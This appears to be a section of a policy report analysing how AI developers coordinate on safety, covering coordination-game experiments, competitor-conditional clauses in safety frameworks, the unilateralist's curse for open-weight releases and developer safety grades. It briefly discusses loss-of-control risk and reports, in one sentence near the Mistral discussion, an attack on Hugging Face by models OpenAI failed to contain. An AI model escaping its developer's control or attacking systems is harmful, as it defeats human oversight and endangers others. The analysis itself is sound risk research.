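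The experimenters tested this by putting some of the same students into pairs with the same payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. Group size therefore explains much of the collapse, but a small group was not enough unless the same people stayed together. The order of moves may also explain part of the contrast with Harrison and Hirshleifer, whose best results came when people took turns.

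*When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that other researchers have repeated the collapse with groups of 6 to 14. But it concludes that such failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when members can talk, see what others chose or experiment without losing much. One experiment preserved high effort in larger groups by starting small, adding people slowly and telling newcomers how the group had behaved. Devetag and Ortmann argue that real life usually offers these conditions, although they admit that few of the studies had checked their designs against real situations.

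The leading AI developers have several of these advantages, since they are few, deal with one another repeatedly, and publish their safety policies. People who download an open-weight model are more like the large anonymous group, except that nobody announces the lowest effort after each round.

### When nobody knows how much care is enough

AI developers also don't know how much care would prevent a catastrophe. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 580 university students in Vienna. The students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token earned every group member €0.05. Contributing cost a student €0.10 per token for the first ten and €0.50 per token after that. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

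In the weakest-link groups, every member had to reach the threshold individually. Some groups knew that it was 15 tokens, while others knew only that it lay between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20. In the total-effort groups, only the sum counted, and the thresholds were ten times as high. Before contributing, the members exchanged non-binding pledges. These were the average chances of reaching the threshold:

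| | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Total effort | 60% | 74% | 50% |

With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did better than the total-effort groups, in keeping with Hirshleifer's optimism. With a wide range of possible thresholds, the weakest-link groups nearly always failed because a few members contributed very little, although the average contribution hardly changed. Only 5% of the students in these groups gave nothing, but at that rate about 40% of random groups of ten would contain at least one such person. And 40% of the actual groups were certain to fail because somebody had given less than the lowest possible threshold.

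Pledges helped, even though nobody had to keep them. In an earlier round without pledges, the weakest-link groups had a 30% chance of success with a known threshold and a 2% chance with the wide range. Each version of the game involved only eight or ten groups, so the percentages are rough, but the drop from 90% to 15% is too large to be explained by chance.

The evidence on total effort is less consistent. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed once people no longer knew the threshold at which danger began, and argues that AI developers face the same problem. In one experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, this uncertainty cut the success rate of total-effort groups from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues found no significant drop in such groups, perhaps because their students mostly kept their pledges.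 For AI developers, uncertainty about the threshold is much more dangerous if a careful company can't make up for a careless one.

### Clauses that refer to competitors

Several developers have written something like Varian's best response into their *safety frameworks*, the published policies on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A *competitor-conditional clause* lets a developer relax a safeguard or a pledge because of what rivals do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the frameworks of 13 organisations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The clauses of the four best-known companies were as follows at that time:

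| Developer and date of framework | What triggers the clause | What it permits | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Lower safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" dangerous capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it | Lower safeguards for that type of capability | OpenAI must judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |
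| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | A lower level of security | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Meta does not class its model as critical | None |

Meta's version is part of how it defines danger. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could rate an unchanged model as less dangerous after a rival's release. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with tools already available, which may include competitors' models.

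OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the four. It lets the company lower its standards toward a careless rival's, but the company must stay more protective than that rival. Anthropic's clause of May 2025 had no such requirement. A single careless developer is enough to trigger either clause, because both refer to any one rival rather than to the average. A developer may have such a clause and never use it.

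Anthropic broadened its clause over time. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version introduced the wider clause, and version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On that description, even a careful rival could keep Anthropic from pausing if it were close behind.

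Google DeepMind has partly moved away from tying its protocols to what other developers do. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence that September. It still maintained that some measures do society little good unless the whole industry takes them.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which grades developers in its AI Safety Index, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The institute is an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stronger action against AI risk, and several of the reviewers are prominent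 critics of the industry. This may have influenced how much they think the changes matter, but the changes to Anthropic's policy are a matter of record.

### Does a rival's carelessness justify less care?

The developers mainly argue that stricter safeguards achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available without them. Anthropic reasoned in 2025 that it would then add little to the risk. OpenAI wrote that a careless rival would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the danger. Williams and colleagues also suspect a commercial motive, since safeguards take time and money, although this reason appears in none of the frameworks.

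The argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who can choose between two equally capable models will pick the one that doesn't refuse, so the safeguards on the other may save nobody. Williams and colleagues point out, however, that the terrorist has to know that the unguarded model exists and can help, and has to be able to switch to it easily. If it is an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware, a well-known hosted model may be more practical. The two models must also be no more useful together than separately, which is unlikely if they have different strengths.

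The argument that relaxing standards adds little risk when a rival is already careless is much weaker for accidents and loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second with the same chance nearly doubles the risk of an escape. If one careful organisation among the ten relaxed its standards to the tenth's level, the total risk would rise from 5.9% to 10.5%.

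A developer also needs to know that its rival is careless. Williams and colleagues explain that it would have to judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, which is hard because companies keep some safeguards secret and struggle to evaluate even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe that a competitor is less careful.

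Such mistakes could spread, because a developer that lowers its safeguards after wrongly concluding that a rival's are weak gives a third developer a reason to do the same. Williams and colleagues describe both a sudden race to the bottom set off by a single defector and a gradual decline in which each company makes a change that looks harmless in isolation. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above the careless rival's would slow this process, but standards could still fall whenever the least careful developer lowered its own.

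Mengesha is more sympathetic to the form of Anthropic's earlier clause, since a public rule about how a company will respond to its rivals helps companies coordinate. He objects that the clause only relaxes commitments and does nothing to limit the harm. In the experiments, pledges raised effort because people told one another how much they would contribute. A developer could similarly promise to tighten its safeguards if its rivals did the same.

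### Reasons for restraint

A developer may also have selfish reasons to stay careful when others are not. Williams and colleagues mention customers' trust, a head start on future regulation and protection from scandal. Legal liability may be another, because a company that removed a safeguard it had introduced against a known danger would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A careful company gets these benefits whatever its rivals do, so the argument for matching the least careful developer does not apply to them.

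Fear of the catastrophe can have the same effect. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or to race towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both states. The best choice depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner would gain, how far ahead the leading state is and how uncertain the technology is.

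If a state thinks that losing control would be bad enough, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. When both states think so, they can both pause without trusting each other. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, each would pause only if it expected the other to do so, as in the weakest-link experiments. If both fear defeat more than catastrophe, they race. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain less, and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

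Roussel and colleagues believe that governments and the public are taking the danger more seriously, which would make a pause more likely, but they concede that the conditions for one seem limited at present. Their model has only two players, and the minimum-effort experiments suggest that an arrangement based on trust would be harder to maintain among many, even if all of them wanted it to succeed.

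In one case in the model, the leading state pauses while the weaker state races, because the weaker state sees a chance to overtake and doesn't fear the catastrophe enough to stop. The leader stays careful because it expects to do better that way than by racing too. Self-interest can therefore keep careful players from lowering their standards without making the least careful player any safer.

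## How well-meaning holders make the same mistake: the unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning developer that never relaxes its standards because of a rival can still misjudge a single decision and do what a reckless one would do. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that such mistakes become more likely as more people are free to act alone.

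In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everyone. None of the nations is selfish, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic of twenty estimates, which is also the one most likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, and they also give a real case. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants overran large areas of farmland.

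### The model

Suppose that N agents are considering the same step, which has a true value V for the common good. V is negative if the step is harmful. Nobody knows V, so each agent forms an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error independent of the others' errors. Each agent acts if its own estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance that a given agent wrongly approves a harmful step is:

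p = 1 − F(−V)

The chance that at least one of them does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

The same at-least-one formula applies here to errors of judgement instead of accidents. If each agent wrongly approves a harmful step 10% of the time, somebody takes the step 41% of the time with five agents and 65% of the time with ten.

The size of the errors matters as well as the number of agents. The table applies the formula to a step with a true value of −1, assuming the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

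| Standard deviation of the errors | One agent | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| 2 | 31% | 84% | 98% |

If ten agents make errors with a standard deviation of 1, halving the number of agents lowers the risk that somebody takes a mildly harmful step from 82% to 58%, while halving the size of their errors lowers it to 21%. Better testing before a decision could therefore achieve more than keeping the group small. Somebody is also less likely to take a very harmful step than a mildly harmful one. With the original ten agents, somebody would take a step worth −3 only about 1% of the time.

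Good steps hardly suffer, because a group misses one only if every member is too pessimistic.

As in the weakest-link claim, the result depends on one extreme member of the group. But which developer that is depends on chance and may change each time, so a regulator could not reliably identify it in advance from its motives or record.

### Releasing weights

The argument applies well to publishing a model's weights, because any developer that has them can do it, the others cannot stop it, and nobody can take the weights back. Özcan and colleagues write that the decision rests solely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards. Suppose the ten organisations all have models of similar power, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. If nine refuse and the tenth publishes, the nine have only delayed the harm.

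Developers can release a model in stages. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3 on hosted servers for eleven days before it published the weights. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out the day the models were announced. While a model is only on the developer's servers, the developer can still correct a mistake, though eleven days is little time to discover one.

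Developers also have to decide again whether to release each more capable generation of models. If ten organisations each have a 10% chance per generation of wrongly approving a harmful release, the chance that all of them hold back through three generations is only about 4%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem with judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing models. Each addition may look acceptable while the total becomes large. One developer's mistake can also make the next release look safer, because that release is now compared with a model that should have stayed private.

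Developers disagree about the value of openness. In July 2026 more than 200 organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft. It argues that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety because many people can find and fix a model's flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the opposite was at least as likely. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to deploy.

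### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Under this principle, people who act for the common good and know that others could take the same step should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

Under *collective deliberation*, developers would show one another their test results and reasoning before any of them published. If the ten agents whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1 averaged those estimates, they would approve the step worth −1 less than 0.1% of the time, instead of 82%. But a developer may not know who else has a comparable model, and the details of a dangerous ability may be unsafe to share. Well-informed people may also still disagree.

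*Meta-rationality* means that a developer corrects its own estimate without consulting anyone. Its decision to publish matters only if everyone else with a comparable model has declined to publish theirs, so it should consider what their refusal implies. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than their own estimate of an item's value, because the winner is often the person who overestimated it most, a problem called the *winner's curse*.

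Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be when a step is as likely to be good as bad, and both the true values and the errors in agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1. An agent acting alone should go ahead on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. The same formula gives a threshold of about 1.5 for ten agents. If all ten use that threshold instead of acting on any positive estimate, the chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 falls from 82% to 6%, while a step worth +1 still happens 98% of the time. If one of the ten still acts on any positive estimate, the chance of the harmful step rises to 20%.

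Under *moral deference*, a developer keeps its own opinion but leaves the decision to a rule or a group. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". The developer could follow existing laws and customs, call a majority vote among those able to take the step, or imagine how such a vote would go. If five agents each wrongly approve a harmful step 10% of the time, a majority would wrongly approve it only 0.9% of the time.

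Scientists have agreed to wait before. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. National laws help less with weights that anyone in the world can download, because the country that views a release most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

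A vote also requires a decision about who takes part. If only holders could vote, a company that never built a powerful model because it thought the model too dangerous would be excluded, and so would the public. Conformity also may not lead to restraint. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the open-weights letter. A developer that imagined a vote among its rivals might therefore conclude that they favoured publishing, although the letter defends open weights in general, not the release of any particular dangerous model.

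### Whether holders can correct themselves

The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* rejects the assumption that agents simply act on their own estimates. Rational agents with a shared goal would allow for the curse even if they knew nothing about one another's views.

The correction is difficult because if every developer treats the others' silence as a warning, they all stay silent whatever their tests show, and the silence is no longer evidence of anything. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes agents who each see a green light if a step seems good and a red light if it seems bad. The lights are right 75% of the time. Their best policy is to act on a green light only some of the time, and less often as the number of agents grows.

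Suppose ten agents each misjudge a step a quarter of the time, and good and bad steps are equally common and equally important. The group does best if each agent acts on only about 22% of the steps it judges good. This lowers the chance that somebody takes a harmful step from 94% to 43%, but the group then misses 17% of the good ones. A majority vote would approve only 2% of harmful steps and miss 8% of good ones. The essay similarly concludes that rational agents may still make the mistake, and that they do far better by voting.

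Experiments suggest that people do not fully correct for the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a 1994 study by Holt and Sherman. Under conditions that produced the curse, the ideal bid was about 3.00, but people bid 3.78 on average. Under conditions without it, the ideal bid was 2.00 and the average was 2.03. AI developers have more time and expertise than laboratory subjects, but the competitor-conditional clauses in their safety frameworks allow lower standards when a rival is careless and do not require higher ones when rivals hold back.

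### Good initiatives that deference would stop

In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) objects that people are already too reluctant to act alone. They fear punishment, feel loyalty to their group and tend to conform, so giving them another reason to defer would mostly suppress good ideas. His examples of people who did good by defying others include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved Americans escape.

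Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might have gone worse if everyone had followed the principle of conformity. In the 2013 version of their paper, they admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. And if acting alone helped in the past because it offset excessive deference, it will help now only where people still defer too much.

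A well-meaning developer could also do harm by withholding a model. Commey argues that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. In his illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. If the model were withheld, 50% of defenders would still lack the capability after a year, compared with 39% of sophisticated attackers. But a release would also help casual attackers, few of whom could have found a substitute. Commey does not conclude that publishing is generally better.

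Hornbein's objection is convincing for AI only if developers are too reluctant to publish. Commey describes incentives both to publish and to withhold. A company that sells access to its model profits from keeping the weights private, while one that wants to attract users or undercut a rival may gain from publishing them, even if that harms other people. If one company in ten publishes its weights, the other nine cannot reverse the release by keeping theirs private, so the opposing incentives do not cancel out.

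Another drawback of deference is that a norm against acting alone makes powerful groups better at coordinating, which the 2013 paper illustrates with a cartel of mafia bosses. If the leading AI companies agreed not to publish weights, they might protect the public, but they would also protect their own revenue from cheaper competition.

### Whether institutions catch the mistakes

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most situations. In the model, one agent's approval is enough for an action to go ahead, whereas institutions often provide later checks. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because years of trials will follow. Similarly, international negotiations can stop a single city from altering the climate.

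Armstrong makes exceptions for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and *tail risks*, meaning small chances of extreme harm. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would belong to all three categories. Tail risks are especially troublesome because there is little data about them, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, this corresponds to large errors. The finding that very harmful steps are unlikely depends on errors being small compared with the harm, so it gives little reason to think AI catastrophes are unlikely.

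After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can still patch software or prepare vaccines, but no one can reject the model as they could reject a drug after a trial. Any check on the decision to publish has to come before publication. Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such testing could reduce the errors in developers' estimates, and a rule against releasing models that fail would take the decision away from the most optimistic developer.

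### Developers with something to gain

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but commercial developers have other motives too. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) lists some selfish reasons for openness. It helps a company recruit researchers who want to publish their work, and giving software away can increase demand for its paid services.

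Profit makes a harmful release more likely than the original model implies. Suppose each of the ten agents, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1, expects a private gain worth 0.5 and adds it to its estimate. The chance that at least one of them takes a step whose true value is −1 rises from 82% to 98%. The risk may rise by much the same amount if developers sincerely want to do good but the prospect of profit makes their estimates too optimistic.

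The assumption that developers err independently is also doubtful, since they use similar tests and read the same research. Shared errors make the number of developers matter less, just as a flaw in a widely held model makes the number of holders matter less. But commercial pressure can also bias all ten developers in the same direction, making each more likely to approve a harmful release.

A commercial developer also has more to lose than an altruist by raising its own threshold or deferring to a vote, because a rival that publishes first may take its customers. The principle of conformity applies only to those acting for the common good, so it gives a developer that publishes for profit no reason to hold back.

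## How much safety practices differ between developers

The weakest-link claim is true only if one holder is far less careful than the rest. Such differences were assumed in the examples so far, but several organisations have tried to measure them among real AI developers.

The broadest comparison is the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts, most of them academics, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

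| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade | Score, winter 2025 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 | 1st, unchanged |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.31 | 2nd, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 | 3rd, unchanged |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 | 6th to 4th |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 | 5th, unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 | 8th to 6th |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 | 4th to 7th |
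| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 | 7th to 8th |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | new, 9th |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text and a C in its tables. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 points for a C+, so the difference hardly matters.

Reviewers graded against fixed standards, so all nine companies could have passed. Three failed, one each from the United States, China and France. None of the nine is an obvious outlier. Mistral scored only 0.14 points below DeepSeek, and the largest gap between adjacent scores, 0.69 points, separates Google DeepMind from Meta. The companies seem to fall into two groups, three leaders and six stragglers.

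### Where the companies differ most

The spread depends a great deal on the domain.

| Domain | What it covers | Highest grade | Lowest grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B | F | 4 |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, incidents, privacy, military use | B- | F | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies on dangerous capabilities | B- | F | 2 |
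| Information sharing | Openness about models and risks, stance on regulation | B+ | D- | 0 |
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside checks | C+ | F | 4 |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | D+ | F | 6 |

Developers differ most in governance. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Meta's policy looked reasonable as written, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it.

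The differences in risk assessment bear more directly on catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models, including versions that don't refuse requests, for dangerous abilities, and bring in outside testers. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, which included no data on how well its models could carry out AI research. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published little or nothing for reviewers to assess.

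Even the leaders share some weaknesses. None of the nine developers had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone do harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. A dangerous model could therefore cause an accident inside the company before outside testing ended.

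Every company scored low on existential safety, and the reviewers found that none had a credible plan for controlling the systems it was trying to build. The three leaders scored above the rest mainly because they had published more research and supported outside researchers. If a catastrophe came from losing control of a very advanced model, the differences between these companies might therefore matter less than their overall grades suggest.

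The six domains count equally, so the overall score reflects both tests for biological weapons and measures such as watermarks and user privacy. If only risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety counted, the top four would keep their order, but xAI would probably overtake Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Part of those two companies' lead over xAI comes from the current harms domain, where each received a C- and xAI failed. Reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of children.

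### What a low grade can mean

The reviewers relied mostly on what companies had made public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it could not verify what companies said about themselves. It also could not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

To fill some of the gaps, the institute sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. All five that replied ranked above the four that did not.

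In the previous edition, too, the five companies that replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai) took the first five places, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Meta then started replying and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh.

A company with little to report may prefer not to answer the survey, in which case silence is a fair sign of weak practices. But answering can also raise a company's grade directly. Taking part is one of the ten indicators of information sharing, so it would add at most about 0.07 points if those indicators counted equally. The answers themselves can add more, since Google DeepMind and Meta used the survey to describe unpublished whistleblower policies. The data cannot show how much of xAI's 0.52-point fall came from worse practices and how much from saying less about them.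 Its grade for information sharing fell from C to D, and its grade for governance fell from D to F.

Between the editions, the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, while two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The reviewers do not seem to have become harsher overall, because the top three scores each changed by less than 0.1 points. Among the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19 points, almost entirely because the worst score fell.

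The comparison is further complicated by national differences, since American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies answer mainly to binding rules and official standards. The reviewers received a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. They still concluded that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reflected Chinese regulation more than the companies' own initiative. When the institute wrote its summary, no binding Chinese rule explicitly covered the catastrophic risks of frontier models, so compliance alone would be weak evidence of care about those risks.

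Mistral disputes its grade. It told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their weights, because the businesses that use Mistral's models decide how to deploy them and can add the controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP news report, adds that Mistral thinks the grading scheme was designed for closed models and that Mistral says the company complies with the European Union's AI Act.

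Mistral's complaint is partly justified. The Index grades companies on how well they protect safeguards from fine-tuning, which is hardly possible once the weights are public. But a company that publishes weights can still test its models before release, publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many of their models' weights, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the institute contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

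Mistral's defence is that the businesses that download a model choose its controls. If so, Mistral's own grade is weak evidence of how carefully people will run its models, because that depends on thousands of choices that nobody grades.

Constantin (2026), in *A cover for the negligence*, reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has since called the American debate over AI safety a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral would not slow down. He was not replying to the Index, but his charge has some weight because the reviewers' evidence ended in early June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI, ranked second, had failed to contain.

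### Scores for written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares developers only on what they have promised. It scores the published frameworks of twelve companies and was produced for SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit.

The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment and 100% for an exemplary one. A promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two more checked them all.

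| Company | Framework score | AI Safety Index score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | not graded |

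These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its rivals' frameworks would score only 54%. Anthropic's score of 34% is for the policy it had before February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Five companies appear in both comparisons, and they rank in the same order except that Meta's framework scores one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made firmer commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. Google DeepMind also received credit in the Index for work outside its framework.

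The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when grading safety frameworks, although the Index's reviewers did their own scoring. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company, which came third.

Preparations for losing control of AI were weak in both comparisons. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, the lowest for any part of risk treatment. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

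Developers can also have good written policies but poor practices. xAI scored 75% for its written commitments to protect employees who report problems, but the Index's reviewers gave it an F for governance. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the safety results it had promised in its framework. An earlier draft of that framework had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published after Grok 4's release, left the thresholds out.

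Counting the elements in each policy makes the companies look more alike. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, finds that all twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. All but those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI also set conditions for halting the development of a model. But Stelling and colleagues found that most of the commitments to pause use discretionary language, so a policy may contain such a condition and still leave the company free to continue.

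All twelve companies published a framework. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and four more made the promise later. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not kept it, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made the promise. A ranking of published frameworks therefore leaves out many of the companies most likely to come last.

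### From grades to risk

Nobody has measured how much a higher grade or percentage score reduces the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's score on the Index is eight times Mistral's, but that does not make Mistral eight times as likely to cause a disaster. The effect of a higher score could also differ between domains. For example, a tested plan for containing a model probably prevents more harm than a well-written policy on whistleblowers.

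The least careful companies' share of the total hazard depends on how Index scores convert to hazard rates, as two invented conversions show. Suppose each extra point on the Index halves a company's hazard rate. The lowest-scoring company would then be five times as risky as the highest-scoring one and would account for 19% of the nine companies' total hazard. If each point instead cut the hazard rate to a tenth, the lowest-scoring company would be more than 200 times as risky as the highest-scoring one but would account for only 34% of the total. The three lowest-scoring companies together would account for about half the total under the first conversion and about three quarters under the second.

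The weakest-link claim fits these nine companies poorly, even if grades matter a great deal. Several have similarly low scores, so reforming only the worst of them would leave most of the hazard in place.

This result is not very reliable, because both conversions ignore capability, which also affects a company's hazard, and the companies with the best grades tend to have the strongest models. DeepSeek, which came eighth, had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026.

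The lowest grade on the scale is also an F, whether it goes to a company that publishes nothing and does nothing about safety or to a criminal group that wants to cause a catastrophe. A holder a thousand times as dangerous as Mistral could score at most 0.33 points lower. The Index can therefore be used to distinguish a fairly careful company from a mediocre one, but it cannot show how much more dangerous the least careful holders are than the companies that fail.

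### What nine companies suggest about other holders

The nine companies are only some of the holders of frontier models. Neither comparison covers Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, or anyone who has only downloaded a model. Whether the least careful holder is among the nine depends on how many other holders there are and how similar they are to the companies the reviewers graded.

The simplest assumption is that all holders' levels of care are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose reviewers have graded n holders and there are m others. Each of the m + n holders is then equally likely to be the least careful, just as each card in a shuffled pack is equally likely to be at the bottom. Ignoring ties:

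Chance that the least careful holder is among the ungraded ones = m ÷ (m + n)

Suppose nine companies have been graded on safety, and every holder's level of care is drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance that the least careful holder is an ungraded one is then 10% if there is one ungraded holder, 50% if there are nine and 91% if there are ninety-one, whatever the shape of the distribution.

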